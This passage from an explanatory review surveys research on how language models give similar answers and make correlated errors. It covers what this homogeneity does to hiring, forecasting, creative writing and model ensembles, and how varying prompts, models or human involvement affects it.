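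Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the original comparison was with answers to unrelated requests, which have little in common, so these numbers look more striking than they are. Answers to the same request typically have a similarity of about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. But similarities above 0.8 were two to three times as common in the original data as among answers with different ideas, so some of the repetition is real.

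Schaeffer and colleagues also used a language model to label the ideas, which avoids confusing them with wording. Of 750 metaphors for time from 15 models, 81% compared it to a river. However, time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and people have made this comparison since ancient Greece. Neither study measured how varied people's answers to the same requests would be. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) report in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that Wenger and Kenett did compare models with people on creative tasks, and found that models' answers resembled each other much more than people's did.

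Models also make similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models and found that, on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. Some wrong options are probably more plausible than others, so shared training needn't explain the whole difference. But the overlap was greater among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

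Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average correlation of 0.77 among three models' errors in forecasting events. Yes-or-no outcomes may have inflated this figure, as in the forecasting data discussed earlier. Numerical estimates avoid this problem, and for these *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different small models. With that correlation, averaging 30 models removes only about as much error as averaging 1.65 models with unrelated errors. The study found no sign that models from the same family were more alike than others.

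When language models make similar judgments, they can affect even people who never use them. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms had ranked applicants independently and at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model instead, about 20% got none.

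### Agreeing on the right answer

People who become more accurate usually become more alike, because they make fewer mistakes and so have fewer differences. Good recruiters, for example, would agree about many applicants, and twenty firms that reject the same applicant may all be right. It is therefore unfair to judge how much firms agree by comparing their decisions with random rankings.

People can learn good judgement from an AI as well as bad. In another experiment by Glickman and Sharot, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots on a screen were going from left to right. When they worked with an algorithm, they gave each estimate before seeing the algorithm's. Their average error was 15.0 percentage points alone and 13.5 with an accurate algorithm. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their own estimates by about 2 points.

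But people may not notice which kind of influence is affecting them. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had influenced them about equally. So it would be unwise to rely on users to absorb only an AI's good judgements.

Evidence that skilled people have absorbed AI errors outside the laboratory is weak. Spiro examined 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards the answers that language models later gave, but they also moved towards the truth. After allowing for this, Spiro found no clear sign of a separate influence from AI.

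That is only slightly reassuring. The study had about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as its own estimate. The second set of forecasts came from early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's launch, so few forecasters were probably using it heavily. Those who were had an earlier model than the ones whose answers Spiro compared with the forecasts.

### Choosing, editing and starting without AI

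People don't have to accept an AI's first suggestion, so their own choices might preserve variety. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (Hosanagar and Ahn, 2026) tested this with 285 students, who wrote one story without AI and another the next day with ChatGPT 3.5, a very old model. One group only approved or rejected the AI's work. Another came up with the idea and outline before the AI wrote the text. A third worked with the AI throughout.

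Stories from the group that only gave approval were less varied in genre and content. Their quality ratings also changed less favourably than those of students who worked with the AI throughout, by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. Students who planned their own stories avoided the clearest losses and took about the same time overall. But the approval group was told not to contribute ideas, which is stricter than how most people work.

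Editing alone may not be enough to keep people's work from becoming more alike. Doshi and Hauser's participants wrote their own stories and could ignore the AI's ideas, yet their stories still became more alike. They got those ideas at the start, when a suggestion can affect everything that follows. The two experiments suggest that people should think of their own ideas before asking an AI, although neither directly compared early suggestions with late ones.

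### Varying the prompt or the model

Changing the prompt can make a model's most common idea less dominant. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five ways of asking for a more original metaphor, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling images. The most effective wordings reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be sorted by idea. But the effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More of the new answers were also too hard to classify, so the comparison is less certain.

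New prompts may do even less to change a model's mistakes. In the forecasting experiments described earlier, telling an AI to reason differently had almost no effect on how closely its errors matched people's.

Using several models has a similar limit. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right more than 90% of the time on one dataset, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the researchers' measure, the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent models.

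Adding weaker models made the errors more varied. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six of the strongest, the number of effectively independent models rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of all 11 was right 91.5% of the time, slightly below the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok. On a second dataset, where the strongest models were much less accurate, the mixture did best. More variety can therefore help if it doesn't add too many mistakes.

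Even in a large collection of models, all of them can fail on the same problems. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems and found that every model failed on 5.2% of them. On an easier set of questions, always picking a model that answered correctly, when there was one, would have given 96.7% accuracy, compared with 92.3% for the best single model. Software built to pick the right model for each question achieved almost none of this gain.

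Another person may sometimes add more variety than another AI. In the photograph study described earlier, a person's and a program's mistakes overlapped less than two programs' mistakes did. But a second person adds less variety if they have consulted the same AI, which is becoming hard to rule out. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human metaphors to compare with those from models, but abandoned the comparison because they suspected AI had written most of the submissions.
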